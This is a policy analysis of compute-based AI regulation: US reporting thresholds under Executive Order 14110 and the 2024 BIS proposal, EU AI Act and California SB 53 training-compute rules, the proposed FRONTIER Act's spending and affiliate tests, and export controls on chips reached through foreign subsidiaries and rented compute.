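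Lawmakers could base a compute rule on one part of the definition of a lease, the right to decide "how and for what purpose" an asset is used. They could drop the requirement of an identified asset, because a developer that chooses the model and the data can carry out the same training run on whichever machines the provider picks. Some cases would still be hard, such as when a company pays a provider to train a model to its specification. Both make decisions about the run, and lawmakers would have to specify whose decisions count.

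The figures in company accounts can't replace a count of operations either. Meta reports its cloud contracts in one sum with servers, data centres and consumer devices, and nobody can convert that sum into FLOP. Accounts also come out weeks after the quarter they cover, by which time a 90-day training run may be over. A regulator could still use them as a lead. If a developer's commitments double in six months, the regulator could reasonably ask which clusters the money will pay for and when they will start running.

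A regulator would also need to know who owns the chips, because the owner can check compliance and enforce the rules. CoreWeave knows how many chips each customer has reserved and can switch them off. The customer knows which model it is training and how many operations the run has used across all its providers, so a regulator would need information from both to apply a rule about training runs.

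## The US reporting rule for training runs and computing clusters, 2023 to 2025

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* calls the first living example of a compute threshold. The order set separate thresholds for training runs and computing clusters, so the same leases and subsidiaries could affect the two differently. The Commerce Department spent the next year turning the order into detailed rules, but President Trump revoked the order before the rules were final.

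### What the order required

*Executive Order 14110* (2023) relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence. It required companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, their safety test results, and who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Anyone who might "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

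Until the Commerce Department set its own thresholds, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. A cluster counted only if it had a theoretical maximum speed of 10²⁰ operations per second, a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and all its machines "physically co-located in a single datacenter".

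A cluster of chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, needed 100,000 of them to reach the cluster threshold. But about 8,000 such chips, working at 40% of their rated speed, can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a year. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) acknowledged in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the threshold would miss some clusters capable of training frontier models, but still thought it useful for finding the main companies.

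### Whether a tenant "possesses" a cluster

Neither the order nor the later proposal defined "acquire", "develop" or "possess", so it is unclear whether a developer that rented a cluster had to report it. The law firm Arnold & Porter summarized the proposal in *Commerce, BIS Proposes Rule To Require Reporting From Companies* (2024), whose full title refers to companies that "develop, acquire, or own" clusters. Heim and colleagues likewise describe the order as covering firms "owning or developing" them.

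Possession is usually broader than ownership, since someone who rents a car possesses it without owning it. On that reading, a developer that leases a particular cluster for three years and controls access to it might have to report it. A customer who rents chips by the hour and uses them over the internet probably would not, because the machines stay in the provider's building and under its control.

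The owner had to report the cluster anyway, so the ambiguity matters less than it seems to. If the tenant reported it too, the government would receive two reports of the same cluster, which does no harm under a reporting rule. The bigger problem is that the order did not require the owner to name its tenants, so the government could have had a complete list of large clusters without knowing which developers used them.

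### The proposed rule of September 2024

On 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that also runs export controls, sent a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models. On 11 September, it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). The rule would require companies to notify BIS every quarter of any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including those planned for the next six months. They would then have 30 days to answer questions from BIS.

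This schedule works for short leases because a developer planning to rent chips for a 90-day run starting in July would have to notify BIS by 15 April, before the run began.

BIS also proposed changing what counts as a cluster. It dropped the single-site condition, so two data centres with a fast enough link between them could count as one cluster. However, the text still refers to "data center networking", which might mean only the network inside a building. The proposal also raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, so a cluster with a 200-gigabit network would have counted under the order but not under the proposal.

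The proposal may also have counted less of the computation used to train a model. The order's threshold applied to the total operations used to train a model, whereas the proposal applied to any training run above 10²⁶ operations. It defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, and mentioned techniques from both pre-training and fine-tuning. If a developer used 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ for later training, the model's total would be 1.2 × 10²⁶, which is over the order's threshold. Under the proposal, the developer could argue that these were two smaller runs and that it had nothing to report.

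BIS defined the unit of measurement more carefully. AI chips mostly multiply two numbers and add the result to a third, and the proposal counts each such step as two operations. Otherwise, a developer could count each step as one operation and halve its reported total without changing the training.

The proposal may also have left out existing clusters. The order covered those who "possess" a cluster, but the proposal covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession" of one. Read literally, the proposal would not have required a company to report a cluster it already had when the rule took effect. BIS probably didn't intend this, since its explanation of the rule mentions companies that "have developed" large clusters. Germany's debt brake similarly did not affect permissions to borrow that already existed at the end of 2010.

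The reporting duty applied to each "covered U.S. person", which meant American citizens and permanent residents, anyone located in the United States, and entities organised under American law, including their foreign branches. Unlike a branch, a subsidiary is a separate entity, so an American subsidiary would have reported its own clusters and runs, while one organised abroad would apparently have had no duty of its own.

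The proposal did not require a parent company to add its subsidiaries' or affiliates' clusters to its own. BIS defined "company" to include "any other organized group of persons", and might have argued that this covers a corporate group. The argument would have been weak, because the reporting duty fell on entities organised under American law, and a corporate group as such is not organised under any law.

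### An example with 180,000 chips

Suppose a developer can use 180,000 chips, each rated at 10¹⁵ operations per second. It owns 60,000, an affiliate owns 60,000, and it rents the other 60,000 from a compute provider. Each group is at a separate site.

Speed of each site: 60,000 × 10¹⁵ = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second

Speed of all three: 3 × 6 × 10¹⁹ = 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations per second

Together the chips are almost twice as fast as the cluster threshold, but no single site reaches it, so nobody has to report a cluster. The developer then trains a model at one of the sites for 90 days, with the chips working at 40% of their rated speed:

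6 × 10¹⁹ × 0.4 × 7,776,000 seconds ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations

The developer must report this run, which passes the threshold after about 48 days. The same would be true at any of the three sites, because the number of operations used to train a model is the same whoever owns the chips. Whether the machines meet the cluster threshold depends on where they are, how they are connected and who owns them.

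In this example, location matters more than ownership. If the developer bought all 180,000 chips and left them where they are, there would still be no cluster to report. Treating a developer and its affiliates as a single unit, as the German court treated the core budget and its special funds, would change this only if the rule also counted separate sites together.

Ownership matters once the chips are in one place. The table shows who would have to report a cluster if the same 180,000 chips were arranged in different ways. A "fast" network is one above 300 gigabits per second.

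| Arrangement | Order of 2023 | Proposal of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Three sites, no fast links between them | Nobody | Nobody |
| Three sites, fast links between them | Nobody | Possibly the owners |
| One site, one fast network, one owner | The owner | The owner |
| One site, one fast network, three owners | Unclear | Unclear |
| One site, three separate networks | Nobody | Nobody |

The three owners' chips are on one network and together form a cluster over the threshold, but each owner could say that it possesses only a third of the cluster. A clause on affiliates would help, at least for the chips that belong to the developer's own group.

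The single-site condition made sense because, as Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, training a large model required chips in the same place, so three distant sites could not replace one big one. But the condition becomes less useful as developers learn to train across sites. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists distributed training among the main threats to this kind of regulation. Even without distributed training, a developer can run separate experiments at separate sites, so its largest site is a poor measure of how much research it can do.

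### Reports from compute providers

In the example, the government learns of the training run only if the developer reports it honestly. A compute provider could supply a second, independent record. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that providers identify their largest customers, much as banks must to prevent money laundering. The order adopted part of this proposal, but only for foreign customers.

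Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a provider would track each customer's total operations using the chip-hours it already bills, without looking at the customer's code or data. With the chips in the example, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, which a customer using 60,000 chips would reach after about 24 and 39 days. The provider would cut off access if it had not finished its checks when the customer reached the threshold, after 48 days.

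These checks would cover the customer's directors, the purpose of the computing and any subletting. The provider would also have to identify the customer's *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately control it or own at least 25% of it. If two subsidiaries of the same parent rented chips separately, the provider could then discover the connection and add their chip-hours together. This would resemble consolidation in company accounts, but would cover only chips rented from that provider.

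A provider's count is an upper limit on the size of any one training run, since customers also use rented chips for experiments and for serving finished models. Egan and Heim estimate that a developer may use two to four times as much computing power as the training itself requires. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest that providers also use signs such as network traffic and power use to work out what kind of task the chips are doing. In one set of tests, software identified AI tasks correctly 95% of the time, but the researchers had run most of those tasks themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if mistakes lead to reports to a regulator.

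A customer could also split a run between providers. Suppose the developer trains its model for 30 days with each of three providers, using 60,000 chips each time. The whole run still uses 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations, but each provider records only about 0.6 × 10²⁶. Bank customers similarly split transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold above which American banks had to report them, and Congress made such splitting a crime.

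Heim and colleagues suggest that providers track the computing speed available to a customer as well as its total operations. Each of the three providers would then notice that its customer had enough chips to cross the threshold in 48 days, even though the customer left after 30. They also argue that splitting a run would be impractical, because each new generation of models needs about ten times as much computing power as the last, and a developer would therefore need more than ten providers to stay below a threshold set just above current models. This is true of a run ten times the threshold, but the run in the example would need only two providers. Providers could catch more split runs by sharing records, although they would need to avoid breaking antitrust law.

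### Privacy, cost and in-house data centres

SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies, objected that developers ordinarily have good business reasons not to tell a provider about their models. It said that if the government asked providers for such details, it would probably learn nothing and would drive customers to foreign competitors. This is a good argument against making providers report a model's design or test results, but a much weaker one against making them report chip-hours and customers' identities, because providers need most of this information to bill their customers.

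Under any national scheme, providers risk losing customers to other countries. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, supported a compute threshold in its comment on the separate rule for cloud customers, but warned that identity checks by American providers alone would not achieve the rule's aim. It recommended working with allies on common requirements.

Banking shows how expensive customer checks can become. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on compliance with financial crime rules in 2022. The scheme they propose would affect far fewer customers, since few companies rent enough chips to train a frontier model. They also note that banks largely ignored their reporting duties from 1972 until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000 in 1985, so even a cheap scheme would achieve little without enforcement.

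The direct reports to BIS would have taken companies very little time. BIS estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the paperwork. For 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) considered quarterly reports insufficiently justified and asked for annual ones. But a developer can start and finish a 90-day run between two annual reports, so BIS would often have learned of the run too late to ask about safety precautions before it began.

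Developers that build their own data centres pose a more serious problem. In the example, an independent provider has records for only a third of the chips. Heim and colleagues say a company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its computing internal. Egan and Heim would consider extending their scheme to such companies, though they think this would probably require new legal authority. Even then, the company would be checking itself. An affiliate that rents chips to the developer is hardly more independent. Heim and colleagues see a similar danger when a provider and a developer are close business partners, such as Microsoft and OpenAI.

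They suggest outside inspections, protection for whistleblowers and a register of chips that records sales and transfers. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule* (2024), a submission from the Future of Life Institute, Chaudhry also asked BIS to set up a register to track large collections of chips. Such a register would do more than provider reports to close the gap in the example, because regulators could add up all the chips owned by a developer and its affiliates, wherever the chips are. It would not show who was renting the chips, so regulators would still need records from providers.

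### The end of the order

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (letter to Congress, White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The deadline for comments on the BIS proposal had passed the previous October, but BIS had not issued a final rule, so the quarterly reports never began. A further order from Trump required a review of everything agencies had done under the revoked order, which left the proposal's future uncertain. The EU and California have since put training-run thresholds into force.

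## The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and the proposed FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would add a federal training-run threshold to those of the EU and California. All three count the operations that go into a model, so a developer that rents its chips reaches the threshold at the same point as one that owns them. Subsidiaries are a bigger problem because each law must also define which company owes the duties, and a group can sometimes divide the work so that no single company clearly meets the definition.

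### The EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The term means capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The company responsible must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They can also apply to a model below the threshold if the Commission classifies it as a systemic risk.

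Article 51 refers to the "cumulative amount of computation used for training" and makes no exception for rented chips or for work by a subsidiary. If a parent company trains a model with 0.6 × 10²⁵ operations and its subsidiary continues training it with another 0.6 × 10²⁵ on rented chips, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁵ and the presumption applies.

The EU AI Act places the duties on the model's "provider". Under Article 3, this is the company that develops a general-purpose model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, not a company that rents out computers. A parent company therefore keeps the duties if a subsidiary trains the model but the parent sells it under its own name. If the subsidiary sells the model under its own name, the duties fall on the subsidiary.

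Under a rule of thumb in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is about 0.7 × 10²⁵, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a provider, evaluate the model itself, and restrict the model or take it off the market. Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A provider risks this fine if it gives a false count when the Commission asks for one.

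### Which operations count

The preamble to the AI Act counts the computation used in all "activities and methods intended to enhance model capabilities prior to deployment". The Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, asked outside experts how to calculate this total. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025) proposes counting every computation that directly changes the finished model's parameters, with limited exceptions. It would leave out abandoned experiments because they add to general knowledge rather than to a particular model.

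Erben and colleagues would also excuse developers from tracking very small contributions in detail. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, a language model whose developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, while training the original model had taken 4 × 10²⁵, about 80,000 times as many. The average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. Training that uses this little computing power can still greatly improve a specific and possibly dangerous ability, so they would let regulators require developers to count it.

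*Synthetic data*, or training data generated by another model, is harder to deal with. Erben and colleagues would leave out the operations used to generate it, because developers can reuse the data for other models and an auditor can hardly tell which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the act's preamble counts synthetic data generation, and the Commission's guidelines also include it. But they see no reliable way to assign the new model a share of the operations used to train the model that wrote the data. A developer could train a large model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, keep it in-house, and use it to write data for a smaller one trained with 0.8 × 10²⁵. On their approach, the smaller model stays below the threshold.

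A group can also train several models and combine them. Take three subsidiaries that start from copies of one base model, which took 0.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Each adds 0.1 × 10²⁵ to specialise its copy. The total depends on how the group puts the copies together:

| How the group combines the copies | What Erben and colleagues would count | Total | Over 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merges their parameters into one model | The base once, plus all the added training | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
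| Makes each copy one part of a larger model that uses only some parts at a time | The largest copy | 0.9 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Keeps three models and sends each question to the best one | Each model separately | 0.9 × 10²⁵ each | No |

Erben and colleagues concede that counting only the largest copy could let developers hide operations, though they have seen no evidence of this. A clause on affiliates would not change the totals, because this method leaves out operations spent on the other copies even when one company does all the work.

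Researchers also disagree about how to treat safety training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting computing power and development costs. They are meant to leave few loopholes and give consistent results across companies and countries, without discouraging developers from reducing risks. A developer close to a threshold might skip some safety training if every operation counted. Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety techniques because it is often hard to separate them from techniques that make a model more capable. For operation counts, they seem to be right. If safety training takes as few operations as Tülu 405B's training on better and worse answers, it will almost never push a model over a threshold, so an exemption would protect very little and would be easy to abuse. A test based on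 spending is more likely to discourage safety work, because staff and testing can cost a lot.

### Two ways to measure a training run

The *hardware method* multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed and the running time, and then by the share of peak speed that they achieve. For language models, that share is usually between 20% and 60%. The *parameter method* ignores the chips and starts from the model:

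operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the pieces of text that a model processes. For each token, the model needs about two operations per active parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to calculate how to correct its parameters.

The parameter method gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for Llama 3.1, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, a difference of about 6%. Meta trained the model on 16,384 H100 chips. If each ran at an assumed 40% of a peak speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second, they would have reached 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations after about 67 days. If Meta had declared a run of only 30 days, the hardware method would give 1.7 × 10²⁵, less than half the parameter method's figure. A regulator would have good reason to question that gap, because the two methods typically agree to within a factor of two even when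 an outsider has to guess some of the inputs.

Neither method depends on who owns the chips, but ownership affects who can confirm the inputs. A compute provider knows how many chips its customer rented and for how long. It may not know how efficiently they ran. Suppose a customer rents 3,000 chips with the same peak speed for 90 days:

At 20% of peak speed: 3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.2 ≈ 0.5 × 10²⁵ operations

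At 60% of peak speed: 3,000 × 10¹⁵ × 7,776,000 × 0.6 ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations

The same invoice could come from a run well below the EU threshold or one well above it. The parameter method could show which, but it requires the size of the model and of its training data, which developers often treat as secrets. Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware method for regulation because it is simple and reveals less, but they would still have developers report both figures so that regulators can compare them.

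Another limit of the hardware method is that it works only for chips the developer can monitor, which depends on the type of contract. A developer that pays to generate training data with another company's model over the internet receives the answers and a bill, but can't monitor the chips. The law may include those operations, but the developer may have no good way to count them. For the EU threshold, this is the clearest case in which buying a service instead of renting machines could lower the reported total.

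### California adds up revenue across a group

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, sets its threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model" (a foundation model is a general-purpose model trained on broad data). A developer that uses 0.8 × 10²⁶ operations for pre-training and 0.4 × 10²⁶ afterwards therefore exceeds the threshold. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposal, by contrast, could have allowed developers to present early and later training as two separate runs.

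Renting the chips makes no difference in California either. SB 53 defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold. A tenant uses the chips it rents. Under the revoked US order, by contrast, it was unclear whether a tenant "possessed" a cluster.

A frontier developer counts as "large", and has heavier duties, if it "together with its affiliates" had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. A technology group therefore can't avoid those duties by placing its AI research in a subsidiary that sells nothing. But a laboratory funded by investors could spend billions and have no revenue. If no investor controls it, the investors' revenue does not count, and the laboratory has only the basic duties of a frontier developer.

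The definitions leave open how to count sales between companies in the same group. If a developer earns $300 million from customers and pays $250 million of it to a sister company for computing, the two companies' gross revenues add up to $550 million, which is over the California threshold. Consolidated accounts would cancel the internal payment and show $300 million, which is under the threshold.

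### Two affiliates and one model

SB 53 mentions affiliates in its revenue test but not in its computing test. Suppose company A trains a model with 0.7 × 10²⁶ operations and hands it to its sister company B, which trains it further with 0.5 × 10²⁶. The model's total is 1.2 × 10²⁶, so it is a frontier model. It is less clear that either company is a frontier developer, because neither used 10²⁶ operations by itself. A court might well conclude that the legislature did not intend to add up computing across a group, because it wrote "together with its affiliates" only in the revenue test.

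The computing test refers back to the rule for counting operations, which includes the original training run, so the state could argue that B must count A's operations toward its own total. It could also argue that if A directs the whole project and pays for it, A has "used" the computing power of both companies.

The example of a small firm that downloads a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations and fine-tunes it supports B's case. If B must count A's original run, the small firm must count the original run of the model it downloaded, and it becomes a frontier developer too. The legislature almost certainly did not want that. The words "has used, or intends to use" protect the small firm, but the two sister companies can rely on the same words. The EU's one-third rule protects small firms without creating the same loophole for a group that markets one model. California could do the same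 by adding "together with its affiliates" to the computing test, since the small firm is not an affiliate of the company whose model it downloaded.

### The spending test in the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft from June 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely tracked SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, led the bill that followed in July. In September, LegiScan's legislative database entry, *US HB9925*, listed the bill as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce.

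The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and California's rule on later training, but drops the requirement that the developer itself have used that much computing power. Any entity that has trained, or started to train, a model over the threshold would be a frontier developer. Companies A and B would have less room to argue that they are exempt, and the small firm would be at greater risk of being covered.

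The bill then sorts frontier developers by size, adding in their affiliates and looking back over 36 months:

| Tier | Gross revenue | Spending on AI development | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Publish a report on each new model, report safety incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, register |
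| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessments |

A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending condition, so a laboratory with no revenue avoids the upper tiers. But $50 million over three years is a much lower threshold than California's $500 million in one. The bill also applies the test on the first day of every month, whereas under SB 53 a company that grows quickly in January does not meet the test until the next calendar year.

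The spending test covers amounts "paid or incurred", whether or not the developer has "expensed, capitalized, deducted, or amortized" them. A company *expenses* a cost when it charges the whole amount against this year's profit. It *capitalises* a cost when it records an asset instead, and then *amortises* it, which means charging a part of it each year. The choice can change three-year costs a great deal. In this table, a developer needs $1.2 billion worth of chips for 36 months and uses them only for AI development:

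| Arrangement | Charged against the developer's own profit | Counts under the July text |
|---|---|---|
| Developer buys the chips at the start and spreads the cost over six years | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Developer rents chips for $400 million a year | $1.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| An affiliate buys the chips and lends them to the developer for nothing | $0 | $1.2 billion |

All three developers reach $1 billion under the July text, while only the one that rents would reach it under an ordinary measure of cost. It also doesn't matter whether a contract is a lease or a service, or whether a lease is short enough to stay off the balance sheet, because the developer pays either way. A spending test is therefore better than the balance sheet for finding developers that rent their computing power.

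Buying and renting can still give different results over a longer period. The purchase in the table stops counting after 36 months, although the chips may run for another three years. Rent counts for as long as the developer pays it. Germany's 2022 booking change had a similar effect, because a transfer to the climate fund counted at once but the fund's later spending did not count. The difference matters less for AI developers, since one that buys no chips for three years has probably fallen behind the frontier.

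The more serious weakness is that the money must be "attributable to" AI development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security or evaluation. Suppose a developer spends $2.4 billion on chips and uses some of them to serve customers. It would be a large developer if it attributed 45% of the cost ($1.08 billion) to development, but not if it attributed 40% ($960 million). The bill orders the Commerce Department to write three sets of rules within 180 days, but none of them concerns this split, so developers will decide it themselves, at least at first.

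A joint venture could also keep spending out of the total. When Meta's partners pay for construction at Hyperion, the money counts towards Meta's total only if Meta controls the venture, and Meta's guarantee counts only if Meta has to pay. Meta spends enough elsewhere to exceed the $1 billion threshold anyway, but a similar arrangement could keep a developer close to the threshold below it for several years, until rent payments push its total over.

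### A narrower definition of affiliate

California's definition of an affiliate covers control "directly or indirectly, through one or more intermediaries". The July text covers an entity that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, but only "through an intermediary", which leaves out direct control. Under a literal reading, a developer's wholly owned subsidiary is not its affiliate, but a subsidiary of that subsidiary is.

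| Company | Affiliate under SB 53? | Affiliate under the July text, read literally? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's direct parent | Yes | No |
| The developer's direct subsidiary | Yes | No |
| A subsidiary of that subsidiary | Yes | Yes |
| A sister company with the same direct parent | Yes | Unclear |
| A venture in which the developer owns 20% and has no control | No | No |
| An independent company that rents chips to the developer | No | No |

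This is almost certainly a drafting mistake, as nobody would have a reason to count distant subsidiaries and ignore close ones. But if a developer spends $700 million on AI development and its direct subsidiary spends $600 million, the bill, read literally, counts only $700 million of the group's $1.3 billion, and the developer need not publish a safety framework, hire an auditor or register. A court might correct the mistake, but the bill carries penalties of up to $1 million a day for each violation, and a developer could fairly object to being penalized based on words that Congress left out. Adding "directly or" before "through an intermediary" would fix the definition.

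Neither set of definitions explains what "control" means. A majority of the votes would surely be enough. A right to appoint some of the directors is much less certain to count, as is a contract that reserves a company's entire output for one customer. Statisticians, however, treat both as possible signs of control when they decide whether an entity belongs to government.

### What registration would reveal

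A large developer would have to register before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. A privately held developer's registration statement would have to name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded developer would have to name only owners of 50% or more. Developers would have to update the statement every year, and sooner if the ownership of a frontier model or anything else important in the statement changes.

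These disclosures identify a developer's owners, so the Commerce Department could discover that two private laboratories share a large investor. It would not learn about the developer's five-year lease, its stake in a data centre venture or a subsidiary that holds its chips. Only large developers register, so a company that falls just below $1 billion by leaving out its subsidiary's spending files no statement.

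The bill would let the Commerce Department raise the thresholds for computing, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Under the EU's act, the Commission can adjust the compute threshold in either direction. Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶ because they want regulators to concentrate on the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts for the number of models above 10²⁵ by August 2026 and two earlier dates ranged from 25 to 2,007, and no regulator could examine all the models at the upper end. But there is also a reason to lower a threshold, since better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with fewer operations. The bill directs the department to consider such advances in efficiency, but the department could not lower the thresholds in response.

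### The November version

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call the updated bill the least prescriptive of three serious bills on frontier AI because it contains no binding federal safety standards. They also report that it would leave stronger state laws in place.

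That is a large change from the July version, which would have barred states from imposing new duties on transparency, audits and incident reporting for frontier AI. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as its targets. Under that version, Congress would have replaced California's sound definition of affiliate with a defective one. If stronger state laws survive, a mistake in the federal definition does less damage, because a developer with enough revenue would still have to count its direct subsidiaries under California law.

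Hashim and colleagues report that one of the competing bills, the draft SAFE AI Act, would let CAISI, the Commerce Department's centre for AI standards and testing, require companies to specify and keep to bounds on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Computing power is one of the main inputs. Developers would gain far more from keeping chips outside a limit on computing power than from avoiding a report.

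### Checking the developers' figures

All these laws rely on developers to count their own computing operations. In the EU, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Erben and colleagues think a developer normally knows this shortly before the main training run begins. They would have it submit the number and type of chips, the expected duration and efficiency, and basic facts about the model. The July text of the FRONTIER Act requires less. Neither the published report on a model nor the registration statement has to include the number of operations. The yearly auditor would have wide access to records, but its job is to check whether the developer follows its own safety framework, and only large developers need an auditor.

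Regulators need different checks for false figures and missing reports. A regulator can test a developer's declared figure by comparing the results of the hardware and parameter methods or by asking the compute provider for its records. Erben and colleagues warn that the Commission's legal authority to obtain such records under the AI Act is unclear, and that compute providers may refuse in order to protect their customers' secrets. Operations run on rented chips already count toward the threshold, so the problem there is a lack of evidence to verify them.

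If a developer reports nothing, a regulator has no figures to compare, but it could look for models that perform much better than their developers' known computing power would suggest. Performance gives some indication of computing power, since across 231 language models, those with larger training runs were generally better at predicting text. But a strong result may also come from a better algorithm, so it can justify an inquiry without proving a violation. Erben and colleagues also suggest whistleblower protection, customer checks by compute providers and a database of large clusters, much as other researchers had proposed for the US rule.

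## Export controls, foreign subsidiaries and rented chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies have responded by buying chips through foreign subsidiaries and renting them from data centres abroad, which gives some idea of what developers do when a rule about computing power obstructs them. But an export control forbids a transaction or requires a licence for it, whereas a reporting rule only requires a developer to give the government information. A company that gets round an export control gains chips it could not otherwise have, which is a much stronger motive than avoiding a report.

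### From the buyer's location to the parent's headquarters

BIS, the agency that proposed the American reporting rule in 2024, also decides which chips need an export licence. If the licence requirement depended only on where the chips were going, a Chinese company could set up a subsidiary in Malaysia, have it buy the chips, and use them from Beijing over the internet.

BIS added an ownership test on 17 November 2023. Since then, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. They also need one to supply a subsidiary located anywhere else if its *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of its ownership chain, is headquartered in one of those places.

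In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chip exports, and moved the existing parent test for the most powerful chips into it. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), exporters were unsure whether the government had also suspended the older parent test.

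The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took a year to answer. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, states that the parent test still applies because it predates the Diffusion Rule. Data centres that already had such chips could keep using them "until further notice". On paper, the rule had covered foreign subsidiaries since 2023, although press reports described the guidance as closing a loophole. Enforcement had failed, or at least exporters' confidence that BIS would enforce the rule. A lawmaker who puts a rule on affiliates inside a larger, more controversial package risks the same failure.

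The subsidiaries probably bought a substantial number of chips, but the only total comes from one source, who told the South China Morning Post that it was probably in the hundreds of thousands. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (2026) repeats the estimate, but refers to chips in the headline and servers in the text. A typical AI server holds eight chips, so the version in the text would mean about eight times as many chips. The article also suggests that these purchases could explain a 366% increase in AI chip shipments to Malaysia, but smuggling or ordinary growth in data centres could also explain it.

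The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of companies that exporters may not supply without a licence. In September 2025 it extended these restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but in November it suspended the change for a year. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company's subsidiary generally stays outside the restrictions unless BIS lists it by name.

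### Why ownership tests do not reach rented chips

Suppose an independent company in Singapore buys 10,000 chips and rents all of them to a developer in Shanghai. The buyer has no Chinese parent and the chips never leave Singapore, so the parent test doesn't apply. The developer can still train a model on the chips. In December 2023, Heim and Egan told BIS in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* that its controls did not stop Chinese companies from using restricted chips this way.

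Controlling rented chips is also legally difficult because BIS has traditionally regulated goods that cross a border, and no goods cross one when a customer logs in to a rented computer. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 13 January 2026 to give BIS explicit authority over remote access. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said the bill would treat cloud computing "just like physical chips". The Senate had not voted on its version by summer 2026, according to Gear Live's *The US Is Reportedly Drafting a Rule to Stop China Renting* (2026).

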